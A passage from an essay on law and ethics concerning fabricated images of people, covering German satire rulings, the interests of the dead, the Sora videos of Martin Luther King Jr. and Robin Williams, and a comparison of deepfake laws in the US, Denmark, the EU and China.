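German courts have had to decide how far the law should protect people against drawings. In the 1980s the cartoonist Rainer Hachfeld drew Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, for the magazine *konkret* as a pig mating with another pig in a judge's robes. Hachfeld then drew more cartoons of the same kind. One had a caption addressed to the prosecutor, with the question of which drawing was finally the right one. With another, the magazine printed a letter in which Hachfeld complained that he had to keep drawing little pigs because Strauss gave him no rest.

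The lower courts disagreed about whether the drawings were unlawful, and in June 1987 the Constitutional Court ruled against Hachfeld. It accepted that the drawings were art, and the German constitution sets no explicit limit on artistic freedom. But the court held that the drawings violated Strauss's human dignity, and that artistic freedom had to give way.

The Federal Constitutional Court's later order *1 BvR 519/08* traces the Court's method for judging satire back to this case. Judges first work out the core message beneath the exaggeration. They then examine the message and its satirical form separately, to see whether either expresses contempt for the person. They are usually more lenient about the form, since satire works by distortion.

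Drawing someone as an animal does not automatically fail this test. The Court recognised that cartoonists often do it to exaggerate a person's features or character. But it thought Hachfeld meant to show that Strauss had "bestial" characteristics and behaved accordingly. The Court put particular weight on the sexual behaviour, which it regarded as part of the protected core of intimate life. It concluded that the portrayal was intended "to deprive him of his dignity as a human being".

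Brugger (2003), in *The Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law (Part II)*, explains the ruling by dividing honour into levels. The most basic level is a person's standing as an equal member of the human community, which even criminals keep. The next level is the ordinary respect that people owe each other in public. Calling a man a swine violates ordinary respect, but Brugger thinks Hachfeld's drawings attacked Strauss's basic standing. Brugger adds that, as *Hustler v. Falwell* shows, an American court would have decided the case differently, partly because the German constitution does not rank free speech above dignity and honour.

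The ruling fits the dignity account closely. Hachfeld used no photograph and no software, and nobody could have believed the scene had happened. Waldron's idea of equal rank leads to much the same result, since drawing Strauss as a mating pig places him well below everyone else. The Court's mention of intimate life also raises privacy, but the drawings revealed nothing about Strauss's actual sex life, so the complaint was mainly about contempt.

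The Court's result is easier to defend than its reasoning. Any cartoon of a man as a pig suggests that he is piggish, so it is hard to separate exaggerating someone's character from giving him a bestial one. The judge's robes also suggest a political point, that Strauss and the courts were too close. A drawing of two pigs sharing a trough could have made that point without the sex, which supports the Court. But thin-skinned politicians will find contempt in many drawings, and a rule that lets them go to court over it may frighten cartoonists whose work is much milder than Hachfeld's.

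The Court has also protected people portrayed in novels. Pieroth (2024), in *Die grosse Freiheit der Kunst*, describes the two novels whose bans it upheld, Klaus Mann's *Mephisto* and Maxim Biller's *Esra*. Both had characters based on real people, and the Court thought the books damaged those people's rights so severely that these rights outweighed artistic freedom. In Germany, calling a work fiction or avoiding realistic images is therefore not a complete defence.

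### Ron Sommer's stretched face

The other German case involved a much gentler picture. In 2000 the business magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* illustrated an article about the troubles of the telephone company Deutsche Telekom with a picture of its chief executive, Ron Sommer. He sat unconcerned on the company's logo, a huge magenta "T" crumbling beneath him. The magazine had put a photograph of Sommer's head on another man's body and, as it admitted, stretched the head by about 5 percent.

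Sommer complained in court about his face, not the crumbling "T". He said the magazine had made his cheeks and chin fleshier, his skin paler and his neck shorter and thicker. Two lower courts ruled for him, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the magazine. It reasoned that readers could see the picture was a satirical montage, so the head should not be judged separately from the rest.

The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that judgment in February 2005 (*BVerfG 1 BvR 240/04*). It agreed that the magazine was free to mock Sommer by putting him on the "T". But readers who recognised the montage still could not tell that someone had altered the face, and would assume that Sommer looked like that. People can usually see the distortion in a caricature, whereas a photograph seems authentic. The Court added that it makes no difference whether the editor means well or the change flatters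 the person.

DW's *German Court Limits Photo Manipulation* (2005) reported that the Court had found a violation of Sommer's personal rights. The violation lay in the judgment against him, and the Court did not finally decide his claim against the magazine. It sent the case back to the Federal Court of Justice because nobody had established how much the magazine had altered the face beyond the stretching, or whether the changes were too slight to matter.

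The two rulings protect people against different things. Strauss won because the drawings expressed contempt for him, even though everyone could see that they were invented. Giving Sommer a fuller chin hardly treated him as less than an equal, but the magazine had secretly altered the image of his face. In Sobel's terms, the man on the "T" was a depiction, while the head was a falsified record.

In Sommer's case, the Court was concerned that a photograph implies that the person looks as shown, and that readers cannot discount a distortion they do not notice. The Court objected even to flattering changes that a person has not agreed to, which may make the case look like an application of the consent account. But a consent rule would also cover changes that everyone can see, and the Court was prepared to tolerate those in satire.

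Marsh could therefore raise both objections to the photorealistic fake. The hand drawing and the cartoon from the text prompt are not falsely presented as records, so she would have to argue that they express contempt. The dog's bowl gives her a good argument, although it lacks the sexual element that mattered so much in Strauss's case. The result for the filtered fake may depend on what parents would assume when they saw it. If they thought the pupils had drawn the whole scene, she could object only to the contempt. If they thought the pupils had filtered a genuine photograph, she could also object, as Sommer did, to a change that nobody could see.

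## Deciding cases about the dead

Suppose Helen Marsh dies, and ten years later a former pupil reposts the fake picture of her eating from a dog's bowl. The picture can no longer embarrass her or make her lose a job. Many people would still say he had wronged her, as well as upsetting her children, but it is hard to explain how he could wrong somebody who no longer exists.

### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

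The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it comes only when we no longer exist. He meant this to cure the fear of death, but the same reasoning applies to whatever happens afterwards. An injury has to happen to somebody, and after death Marsh no longer exists to be injured.

The American philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg gave the best-known reply in 1984. They accepted that nobody can harm a corpse, but pointed out that living people have interests in things they will never experience. Suppose a woman spends thirty years building up a school, and a rival secretly bankrupts it the day before she dies. She never finds out, but her life's work has failed. It would be odd if the rival could avoid harming her by waiting two days, until she was dead. On this view the victim is the living woman, whom Pitcher calls the ante-mortem person, and the rival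 defeats an interest she had while alive. Marsh had a similar interest in how people would remember her.

This seems to mean that an event can harm someone years before it happens. Pitcher answered with the example of an American president whose successor turns out to be the last. The catastrophe that ends the country makes it true that the earlier president was the second-to-last all along, without causing any change in him. Similarly, the pupil's post makes it true that Marsh's hopes for her reputation were going to fail. An Epicurean can accept this and still doubt that it was bad for her that they were going to fail, since being the second-to-last president is not a misfortune.

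That dispute is mainly about harm. If a man promises a dying friend to burn her diaries unread and then reads them, he seems to have wronged her even if no other interest of hers suffers, which would be a bare wronging. An Epicurean could reply that we condemn him because we want other people to keep their promises to us.

Allen and Rothman (2024) rely on a similar idea in *Postmortem Privacy*. They consider the interests of the dead a weak basis for legal rights and appeal instead to the interests of three groups of living people. Those who will die one day, whom they call "future-decedents", care now about what others will do with their faces and voices after they die. Relatives and friends need room to grieve, and society as a whole has an interest in treating the dead with respect.

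A legislature can accept all this without deciding whether Epicurus was right, but accepting it changes who counts as the victim. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, before video generators existed, so he could not have worried about them. On Allen and Rothman's view, a rule that protects his likeness today does nothing for him, though it may comfort his children and reassure other living people about how their own likenesses will be treated after they die.

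### What is left of each account

American judges have said since the 1890s that the right to privacy ends at death, mainly because the dead have no feelings to hurt, but they often let relatives sue for an invasion of the relatives' own privacy. Vanessa Bryant recovered about $30 million after photographs circulated of the helicopter crash that killed her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and their daughter. In a similar case in 2010, a California court held that a family has a privacy right in pictures of a relative's body but not in written descriptions of the death.

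A fabricated picture of the crash would tell viewers even less than a written description, but it might distress the widow as much as a photograph. If these rulings are meant to let families mourn undisturbed, they should cover realistic fakes too. A fake can also expose the living directly. For example, a fabricated video of a dead woman being treated for an inherited disease she really had would reveal something about her children's health.

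False light is one of the torts that fit deepfakes best, but it is also the one that courts most firmly refuse to extend to the dead. The EU's GDPR doesn't help much either, since it leaves dead people's data to national law. Denmark, for example, protects it for ten years after death.

Dead people cannot consent, so the consent account has to rely on what they said while alive or on someone else's permission, neither of which is quite the same as consent. Kirkpatrick argues that each person should be the sole author of what they appear to do. If so, nobody else seems able to authorise a new performance after that person dies. Taken strictly, this would forbid even a museum's talking replica of Napoleon. Benn's view that a relative cannot agree to pornography on an unconscious patient's behalf is easier to apply. By the same reasoning, an estate could license a dead actress's likeness for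 a film about her childhood but not for a sexual video.

Whether the dignity account applies to the dead depends on what dignity means. Goodyear connects it with shame and with control over one's image, and the dead have neither. If dignity instead means equal rank, what matters is how the maker treats the person, and people can treat the dead with contempt, for example by spitting on a grave. An Epicurean would say that this offends the living, and a defender of the dignity account could agree and still want a rule against it.

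### Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams on Sora

OpenAI's opt-in rule for the Sora app covered only living people, so users could depict many dead celebrities without asking anyone. Users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and saying crude or racist things, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*.

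Strangers were meanwhile sending Zelda Williams AI videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams, who died in 2014. In early October 2025 she asked them to stop "doing this to him and to me", as TheWrap's *Robin Williams' Daughter Begs Fans to Stop Sending Her AI Videos* reported. Dawn (2025) quotes her comparing the videos to "over-processed hotdogs" made out of people's lives. She also said they were not what he would want. King's daughter Bernice agreed with her and asked people to "please stop".

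Bernice King then contacted OpenAI on behalf of the estate of her father, Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October the company and the estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Representatives of other dead public figures could also ask OpenAI to block those figures' likenesses.

The joint statement objects to "disrespectful depictions", which is a complaint about dignity. It also says that famous people and their relatives should ultimately have "control over how their likeness is used" (quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness*), which is closer to the consent account. Zelda Williams combined the same two ideas when she called the videos degrading and appealed to her father's wishes.

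The complaint was mostly about disrespect, but the remedy gave estates control. The pause also stopped a teacher from making a dignified video of King explaining the Montgomery bus boycott. If another civil rights leader's estate never wrote to OpenAI, users could go on making videos of that person robbing shops. A rule against demeaning videos of any dead person would have matched the complaint better, but OpenAI would have had to decide which videos were demeaning, whereas the opt-out only required it to check who was entitled to ask.

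Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, objects that the opt-out made estates search the internet for misuse that OpenAI could have prevented. An opt-in rule for the dead would have solved this, but it would also have excluded ancient figures such as Cleopatra, for whom nobody can opt in. A company could require permission only for the recently dead, but it would have to choose a cutoff date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, notes that OpenAI had not made clear who counted as a public or historical figure.

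The statement also acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. Bernice King answered that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were just foolishness, and that her father had never been an elected official. American courts protect foolish speech too, as the Falwell case shows. Her point about elected office is stronger, because the best argument for letting people ridicule politicians is that politicians hold power over everyone else, and her father spent his life opposing people with such power.

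Sora did not last long enough to show how the policy would work. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a narrower focus and a shortage of computing power, not to the complaints about dead celebrities. ChatGPT would not offer video generation either, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the service that let other companies' software use Sora. The notice doesn't mention the estates' opt-out. OpenAI had promised to block likenesses in "Sora cameos", so the promise lost its practical use when the app closed. An estate that objects to a new video now has to deal with whichever company's software made it.

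### Dignity in Germany and inheritance in California

German law protects the dead partly for their own sake. Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, first published in Amsterdam in 1936, is about an actor who abandons his principles to rise under the Nazis. Mann based the character on his former brother-in-law, the famous actor Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son obtained an order forbidding a West German publisher to sell the book.

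The publisher complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the order violated artistic freedom. In *BVerfGE 30, 173* (1971), the court separated two rights that the lower courts had treated as one. The right to develop one's personality freely ends at death, because only a living person can exercise it. But the state's duty to protect human dignity continues, since calling dignity inviolable would make no sense if anyone could be "belittled and denigrated after his death". Courts must therefore weigh the damage to the person's memory against artistic freedom, and consider how far the artist has turned the real person into an independent character.

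The judges split evenly on whether the lower courts had struck this balance correctly, so the ban stood. Forschung Frankfurt's *Literatur und Verfassungsrecht* (2011) describes the novel as still banned but available.

California instead treats a famous person's likeness as something heirs can inherit. They control it for 70 years after the death, a period copied from copyright. They don't have to show that a use is disrespectful, but the likeness must have had commercial value when the person died. In 2024 the state added a rule about digital replicas of dead people in films and recordings, with exceptions for uses such as parody and documentaries.

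When someone dies, the German constitution stops protecting their freedom to shape their own life but still protects them from contempt, while California gives their heirs the power to grant or refuse permission. German heirs also have some control over commercial uses, but only for ten years, compared with up to thirty for claims based on dignity. If a coffee company made a respectful advertisement with a replica of an actress forty years after her death, her heirs would have a claim in California but probably not in Germany.

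Other American states range from giving no protection after death to giving it forever. New York's law on digital replicas covers only performers, meaning people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living, so it would leave out a preacher such as King. Louisiana's 2022 law covers digital replicas for fifty years after death. In Georgia, where King lived, the state's highest court ruled in 1982 against a company selling busts of him. The court saw no reason to give a civil rights leader "less protection than an exotic dancer or a movie actress", and held that he need not have made money from his likeness during his life.

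### Rights for everyone or only for stars

In *A Right to Be Left Dead*, Bartholomew (2024) argues that laws like New York's and Louisiana's don't distinguish enough between the living and the dead. A person's interest in dignity mostly ends at death, but a dead star's apparent endorsement can still mislead consumers. Bartholomew would prefer to base a new right on property law, which already allows for both the wishes of the dead and the needs of the living. For example, people may be buried with their jewellery, but the US Constitution does not let anyone inherit a title such as a dukedom.

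The right would last twenty years, about one generation. It would prevent a rush to sell replicas in the days after a star's death, let studios deal with one owner when an actor dies halfway through a film, and give heirs a reason to preserve old recordings. People could give up the right in advance if they wanted everyone to be free to use their likeness.

But the right would belong only to people who had made commercial use of their identity while alive. When anyone else died, their likeness would become free for all to use. Bartholomew argues that this leaves more material for art and new technology, and that worries about privacy fade at death. Platforms would still have to let ordinary people arrange for their accounts to be deleted, so that nobody could build a replica from their old messages. But a single photograph is now enough to make a fake, and relatives or friends will usually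 have one.

Allen and Rothman reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think everyone should have some protection. They also think current laws favour the people who need it least, since celebrities' heirs can often rely on copyright and trademark law too. They want the law to help families who don't want a dead relative's likeness sold. Heirs who sell the likeness might have exclusive control for ten or twenty years at most, while heirs who refuse to sell might have it for the rest of their lives.

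This is more convincing than Bartholomew's restriction if the aim is to prevent people from being wronged. A bus driver's widow has as much reason as a film star's widow to object to a replica of her husband in a gambling advertisement. Bartholomew's restriction makes more sense if the aim is to encourage new films and music, but few people who object to these videos have that aim.

Under both proposals, protection should weaken with time. Allen and Rothman note that intense grief usually eases after about a year, and suggest this as a starting point for rules that protect mourning. Stanley Mosk, a California judge, mocked the idea of unlimited rights by asking whether George Washington's descendants could sue over the dollar bill. In the *Mephisto* case, the German courts also thought a dead man's protection would shrink as the public forgot him.

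Pitcher's theory does not easily explain why fabricated depictions of the dead seem less wrong as time passes. If a fabricated video wrongs the person who was once alive, it should wrong them as much after five hundred years as after five. Pitcher could reply that hardly anyone cares how strangers will see them in five hundred years, or that other people's reasons for making the video grow stronger over time. Unless one of these replies works, a comedian who puts Henry VIII on a dating show has wronged him, which is hard to believe.

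### History, art and free speech

Any right over the dead gives someone influence over how others describe the past. Relatives may want to hide a dead man's crimes or his support for a cause that embarrasses them. Allen and Rothman mention *MJ the Musical*, a Broadway show approved by Michael Jackson's estate, which avoids his disputed relationships with young boys. An estate that controlled every replica could make the same choice for films and classroom videos.

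Bartholomew objects on artistic grounds to giving heirs long-lasting control, arguing that culture changes when each generation rebels against the one before and that heirs tend to approve performances that match the star's old image. Most AI revivals already imitate their originals closely. Heirs with such control could fill concert halls with these copies while refusing permission to a young artist who wanted to do something stranger with the same singer.

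Allen and Rothman would therefore generally protect news reports, biographies and fiction about the dead, and think free speech should count for even more than when the person is alive. They would still consider claims in extreme cases, such as a sexual video or one that shows a dead person saying hateful things they never said. The clips of King making racist remarks might qualify. The clip of him stealing groceries is harder to judge, since it is also fiction about a historical figure, and a court would have to decide whether it was a bad joke or an attack on his memory.

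Kirkpatrick's distinction between depiction and simulation would allow an actor to play King in a film and rule out a replica that gives him new words. But it would also count against a careful documentary that used software to recreate a speech King gave when nobody was recording.

### Whose permission counts

A rule that requires an estate's permission works best when the estate knows what the dead person wanted and cares about it. King's case shows that this can be uncertain. In 2018 a Super Bowl advertisement for Dodge trucks used a genuine recording of one of his sermons, licensed by his estate, which his sons then mainly controlled. His daughter Bernice King and the King Center, which her mother founded, objected. The estate also charged $800,000 for the use of his words and likeness on his memorial in Washington. A rule based only on the estate's permission would allow the truck advertisement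 but forbid an unlicensed classroom video.

Family members may also know less than they claim. In *Schuyler v. Curtis* (1895), a man tried to stop a women's group from putting up a statue of his late stepmother, Mary Hamilton Schuyler, beside one of the suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony. He said she was a retiring woman who would have hated it. But he seemed to know little about her public work, which included founding a school of design for women, and her friends testified that she would have been pleased. He lost the case. The musician Prince left no will when he died in 2016, and his estate went to relatives he was not close to, who have since gone against some of his stated wishes.

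Companies with no connection to the dead person can be worse. Bettie Page, a pin-up model of the 1950s, gave up modeling for religious work and later tried to stop her bondage films from being recirculated. A corporation now owns the rights to her name and likeness and uses them to market sex toys. It has the legal permission that a consent rule would require, but Page herself probably wouldn't have given it. If the company made a sexual deepfake of her, owning the rights would do little to answer the complaint that it was ignoring her wishes.

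Taxes can put even loving heirs under pressure to sell a dead relative's publicity rights. American tax authorities presume that these rights are taxable property, so a family that wants to keep a famous mother out of advertisements may still owe tax on what the advertisements would have earned.

Allen and Rothman propose treating heirs as witnesses to the dead person's wishes. People could write something like a living will for their face and voice, and name a trusted friend to enforce it. If someone left no instructions, heirs would need clear and convincing evidence of what that person wanted. Unrelated companies could not buy control of the person's likeness. This brings the law closer to consent, but it helps only when the person had a view, and few people who died before 2017 had thought about deepfakes.

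Robin Williams left unusually good evidence of his wishes. He put the rights to his name, voice and likeness in a trust and barred their use until 2039, twenty-five years after his death. According to Bartholomew, experts doubt that the restriction will reliably prevent commercial exploitation, and it was not written with fans' jokes in mind. But it makes his daughter's statement that he would not want the videos much more convincing than it would be on her word alone.

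Relatives sometimes make the replicas themselves. Parents of children killed in American school shootings have used AI copies of their children's voices to campaign for gun control. The children were too young to leave instructions, and their parents had the best claim to speak for them. Few people would call the recordings disrespectful, but the parents chose the words, and an opponent of gun control could ask whether a grieving parent may give a political opinion to a child who never had one. This question is serious under a strict consent rule but less so on the dignity account, because the parents were asking people to take the children's deaths seriously.

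### People who leave no estate

Most dead people have no organisation to look after their likeness, and some have no known relatives. If the bus driver in the gambling advertisement had died alone, nobody would grieve over it or be able to refuse permission. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA has partly addressed this for its own members through its 2023 agreement with the film studios, which gives the union rights over the replicas of dead actors who have no identified heirs. Allen and Rothman would prefer that courts appoint someone to represent such people, or that the law forbid digital revivals for a fixed period after every death, so that protection would not depend on having a family.

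A fixed period would not help people who died long ago. Suppose someone animates an 1850 photograph of an enslaved woman, whose name nobody recorded, so that she dances and thanks her owner. Everyone who knew her is dead, and her descendants, if she had any, probably cannot prove they are related to her. The privacy account offers little basis for objecting, because the video reveals nothing about her. The consent account is hard to apply because nobody is left to ask, though she presumably never agreed to the photograph either. The dignity account provides grounds for condemning the video without finding an heir, because the video presents her as content to be property, much as her owner would have done.

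## Telling which account a law rests on

Provisions about who may sue, and what they can win, are often better evidence of the wrong a legislature had in mind than the name of the law. For example, a law that only heirs can invoke would not cover the video of the enslaved woman, because no heir can object to it. A legislature that wanted to prevent contempt for the dead would probably let somebody else complain.

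### Seven questions to ask of a law

1. What do the legislators say they want to protect? "Private life" suggests the privacy account, "control" or "property" the consent account, and "degrading" or "equality" the dignity account. This is the weakest evidence, because politicians choose such words to win votes and judges may never apply them.
2. What does someone have to do to break the law? Under a privacy rule they expose something or pry into it, under a consent rule they use a likeness without permission, and under a dignity rule they humiliate someone. If they must also deceive viewers or damage a reputation, the law partly addresses those separate complaints.
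3. Is permission a complete defence? It usually is under both privacy and consent rules. A law that forbids some pictures even when the depicted person agreed probably rests on dignity, or on harm to the public.
4. Which pictures are exempt? An exemption for matters of public interest, or for what the person has already shown in public, fits a privacy rule. A broad exemption for satire suggests a consent rule that would otherwise forbid too much. A dignity rule has less need of exemptions, because it never covered respectful pictures.
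5. Who may bring a case? If a company that bought the rights can sue, the law treats a likeness as property. If members of an insulted group can sue, it rests on dignity. Prosecutors bring most criminal cases, whatever wrong the law addresses, so their involvement shows little.
6. How long does the protection last? Privacy rights usually end at death. A fixed term that heirs can sell points to property, while a right that relatives can use but not sell is closer to dignity.
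7. What is the remedy? Removal fits privacy and consent about equally well, a licence fee fits property, and an apology fits dignity.

The answers rarely all point to the same account. The second and fourth questions deserve the most weight, since courts decide cases by what the law forbids and exempts. It also helps to check whether the law forbids the picture of the colleague on the Moon, made without asking her, and whether it forbids a humiliating scene that an adult performer knowingly licensed. A law that forbids only the Moon picture rests on consent, and one that forbids only the licensed scene rests on dignity. Many laws forbid neither, because they cover only sexual pictures made without permission.

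The table applies the questions to seven laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law and status | What triggers liability | Main exemptions | Who can act, and for how long | Remedy | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US): in force, with a removal duty since May 2026 | Publishing a realistic intimate fake of an adult without consent, if this causes harm or the publisher intends harm | Matters of public concern; what the person exposed in public or commercially | Prosecutors and a federal regulator; the depicted person can demand removal | Prison, fines, removal within 48 hours | Consent, for intimate images only |
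| DEFIANCE Act (US): bill, passed by the Senate in January 2026 | Making or sharing an intimate fake without consent | Good-faith disclosures, such as reports to the police | The depicted person, who has ten years to sue | Damages of up to $250,000 | Consent, for intimate images only |
| NO FAKES Act (US): bill, on the Senate calendar since June 2026 | Making an unauthorised digital replica available | News, parody and other protected speech | The depicted person, then heirs for up to 70 years | Damages, removal | Consent, in the form of property |
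| Denmark's likeness bill: introduced in October 2026 | Publicly sharing a realistic imitation without consent | Satire and social criticism, unless it is dangerous misinformation | Anyone imitated; lasts until 50 years after death | Removal, compensation | Consent, but only where viewers might be deceived |
| EU directive on violence against women: adopted in 2024, national laws due by June 2027 | Making and publicly sharing a sexual fake without consent, if serious harm is likely | Protected expression, art and science | National prosecutors | Prison, removal | Dignity as the purpose, consent as the test |
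| EU ban on nudification tools: applicable since 2 December 2026 | Supplying or using AI systems to make intimate content without consent, or supplying them without safeguards | Edits that expose no more of the body | Regulators | Fines, withdrawal from the market | Dignity as the purpose, consent as the test |
| China's Civil Code: in force since 2021 | Making, using or publishing a likeness without consent; vilifying or forging one | News, teaching, private study, public interest | The depicted person, then close relatives, with no fixed term | An end to the use, damages, apology | Consent and dignity together |

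### Intimate fakes in American law

*Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, classes the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a privacy and AI governance law. The privacy label fits the law's rule for genuine pictures. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes publishing an intimate photograph of an adult a crime only if the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained it. For "digital forgeries", Congress replaced this condition with lack of consent, presumably because nobody was in a private place when software made the picture.

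One privacy condition still applies to both kinds of picture: the picture must not show something the person "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting. This makes sense for a photograph of a man who undressed on stage, but it is hard to apply to a scene that never happened. A defendant might argue that the condition excuses the frame-by-frame copy of a scene that a pornographic actor had already released, although Kirkpatrick thinks the actor has a complaint about that copy.

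Publishing a fake of an adult is a crime only if it also causes harm or is intended to, so wronging the person is not enough. Congress wrote a different test for children. Their permission is irrelevant, and prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade" the child or to arouse someone sexually. The first kind of intent is close to the dignity account. The same statute therefore relies on privacy for real pictures of adults, consent for fabricated ones and something like dignity for children.

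The removal duty is simpler. Once the depicted person states in good faith that an intimate picture of them is online without their consent, the platform must remove it within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that a platform that follows the removal process is not liable if the picture turns out to be lawful. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to remove whatever people report and little reason to ask whether the picture harmed anyone or concerned a public matter. In practice, this part of the Act may work as a nearly pure consent rule for intimate pictures.

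The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a right they now lack, to sue those who made a sexual fake of them as well as those who shared it. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok, as Bloomberg Government reported. The House had still not voted six months later, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. The bill would amend the existing federal law on genuine intimate images, which allows courts to let victims sue under a pseudonym. That might help people like Zara and Riya, who feared the attention that a complaint would bring.

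Like Benn's rule, both laws require consent only for certain pictures. The laws cover only sexual ones, so neither would help Helen Marsh against the picture of her at the dog's bowl.

The NO FAKES Act has no such limit. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes its aim as giving every individual a "licensable property right" in their own voice and visual likeness. Posting a realistic clip of the colleague on the Moon would require her permission, unless an exemption applied. Heirs could control the right for up to 70 years after a death, according to Particle.news' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act* (2026), the same period as in California. Unlike ordinary property, though, the right could not be sold outright during the person's life, and the U.S. Senate bill would limit an adult's licence to ten years.

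The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Both American bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Denmark's consent rule and its label

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), she said she hoped it would take effect at the new year. She also said somebody had turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She found it very intrusive to see her face and body manipulated, even if the clip ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satirical page.

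Stampe's complaint is mainly about consent, since a label does not satisfy her. The law might not support that complaint. The Danish government's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which it sent to the European Commission before introducing the bill, requires permission only for imitations that viewers might confuse with reality. The explanatory notes exclude a person with neon green skin and pink eyes, and a portrait that looks drawn or painted. They also generally exclude imitations clearly labelled as digitally generated. Under this draft, a realistic picture of a man reading in a library would need his permission if it had no label, but probably not if it had one.

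French criminal law has a similar structure. It forbids sharing generated content that shows a person without their consent if it is neither obvious nor stated that the content is artificial, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). In both countries, someone who read only the word "consent" would overestimate what the depicted person can object to.

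The Danish exemption for satire also has a limit concerning deception. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill allows satire, parody and political criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. The comedian's video of the prime minister auctioning hospital beds would be exempt, since the word "parody" stays on the screen. A satirical clip that realistically depicted a health minister recommending drinking bleach might not be, because it could endanger viewers.

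A labelled nude would seem to escape the draft too, but Denmark's criminal code already punishes sharing material in which someone's appearance has been improperly manipulated, and even producing it if it is sexual. It is therefore worth checking which other laws a new one supplements before deciding that legislators don't care about some wrong.

The most puzzling feature of the Danish proposal is its place in the Copyright Act. The copyright professor Bernt Hugenholtz had called this the wrong legal framework, and the minister was asked to respond to him in a parliamentary committee question (Folketinget, *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, 2025). Copyright normally helps creative work circulate through licences and payment, but the proposed rule is meant to stop imitations from circulating.

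According to the draft's notes, its main purpose is to trigger online platforms' duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to deal with illegal content that people report. The notes allow people to transfer the right to use an imitation by agreement, but rule out collective licensing, in which one organisation grants permission for many people at once, because a person's features are "closely linked" to their personality. They justify the 50 years of protection after death by citing the offence that imitations can cause to survivors and the risk of misinformation, and don't mention income for heirs. Danish legislators seem to have borrowed copyright to get pictures removed, without deciding that people own their faces.

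### Dignity in the speeches and consent in the rules

The EU's ban on nudification tools relies on one account for its justification and another for its test. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the ban, said that these apps have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women (quoted in European Parliament's *AI Act*). When negotiators reached agreement in May 2026, he said the new rules would help against AI systems that compromise "fundamental rights or human dignity".

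However, the ban covers only intimate content made without consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it applies to AI systems built to make such content, to systems that lack reasonable safety measures against it, and to those who use systems to make it. The ban would not cover an app that put Muslims' faces into videos of people eating from dogs' bowls, however degrading the result. Nor would it cover an app that made humiliating sexual scenes only of performers who had agreed to them.

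The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that altering an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the intimate parts and doesn't change the nature of any sexual activity. Adding a dog's collar to a genuine nude photograph of a woman would probably not count, even though it would make the picture much more insulting. A dignity rule would have to treat that edit as important, so this exception also suggests that the law doesn't rest on dignity.

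Legislators have good reasons to write the rule this way. Almost everybody agrees that making a nude picture of someone against her will degrades her, so lack of consent is a workable sign of degradation, and using it spares regulators from ruling on taste. But the sign is imperfect. If the surgeon who generated a picture of his patient's reconstructed chest had forgotten to ask her first, he would have made intimate content without consent but shown her no contempt.

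The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women mixes the accounts in the same way. Its preamble traces such violence to historically unequal power between women and men, which is close to the claim that sexual fabrications degrade women as a group. But the offence it requires member states to create depends on consent and on a likelihood of serious harm, and it protects men as well. The offence also covers only pictures that the maker then makes accessible to the public, so the man who showed the nude of his colleague to two friends might not have committed it. National legislatures may go further and punish creation alone, as England has.

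### Two tests in China's Civil Code

China's Civil Code, by contrast, uses the language of dignity in the rule itself. Article 1019 forbids infringing someone's right to their likeness by vilifying it, defacing it or forging it with information technology. It separately requires consent, with some exceptions, to make, use or publish a person's likeness. The previous law forbade only using a likeness for profit without permission. The new consent requirement covers the colleague on the Moon, and because it applies to making a likeness, it also appears to cover the hidden video in Öhman's case.

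The Code defines a likeness as an external image by which people can identify someone, including drawings and sculptures. Marsh could therefore rely on the Code against all four versions of the picture at the dog's bowl, even the one a pupil drew by hand. Satire is not on the list of exceptions, so a cartoonist would have to persuade a court that the drawing served the public interest.

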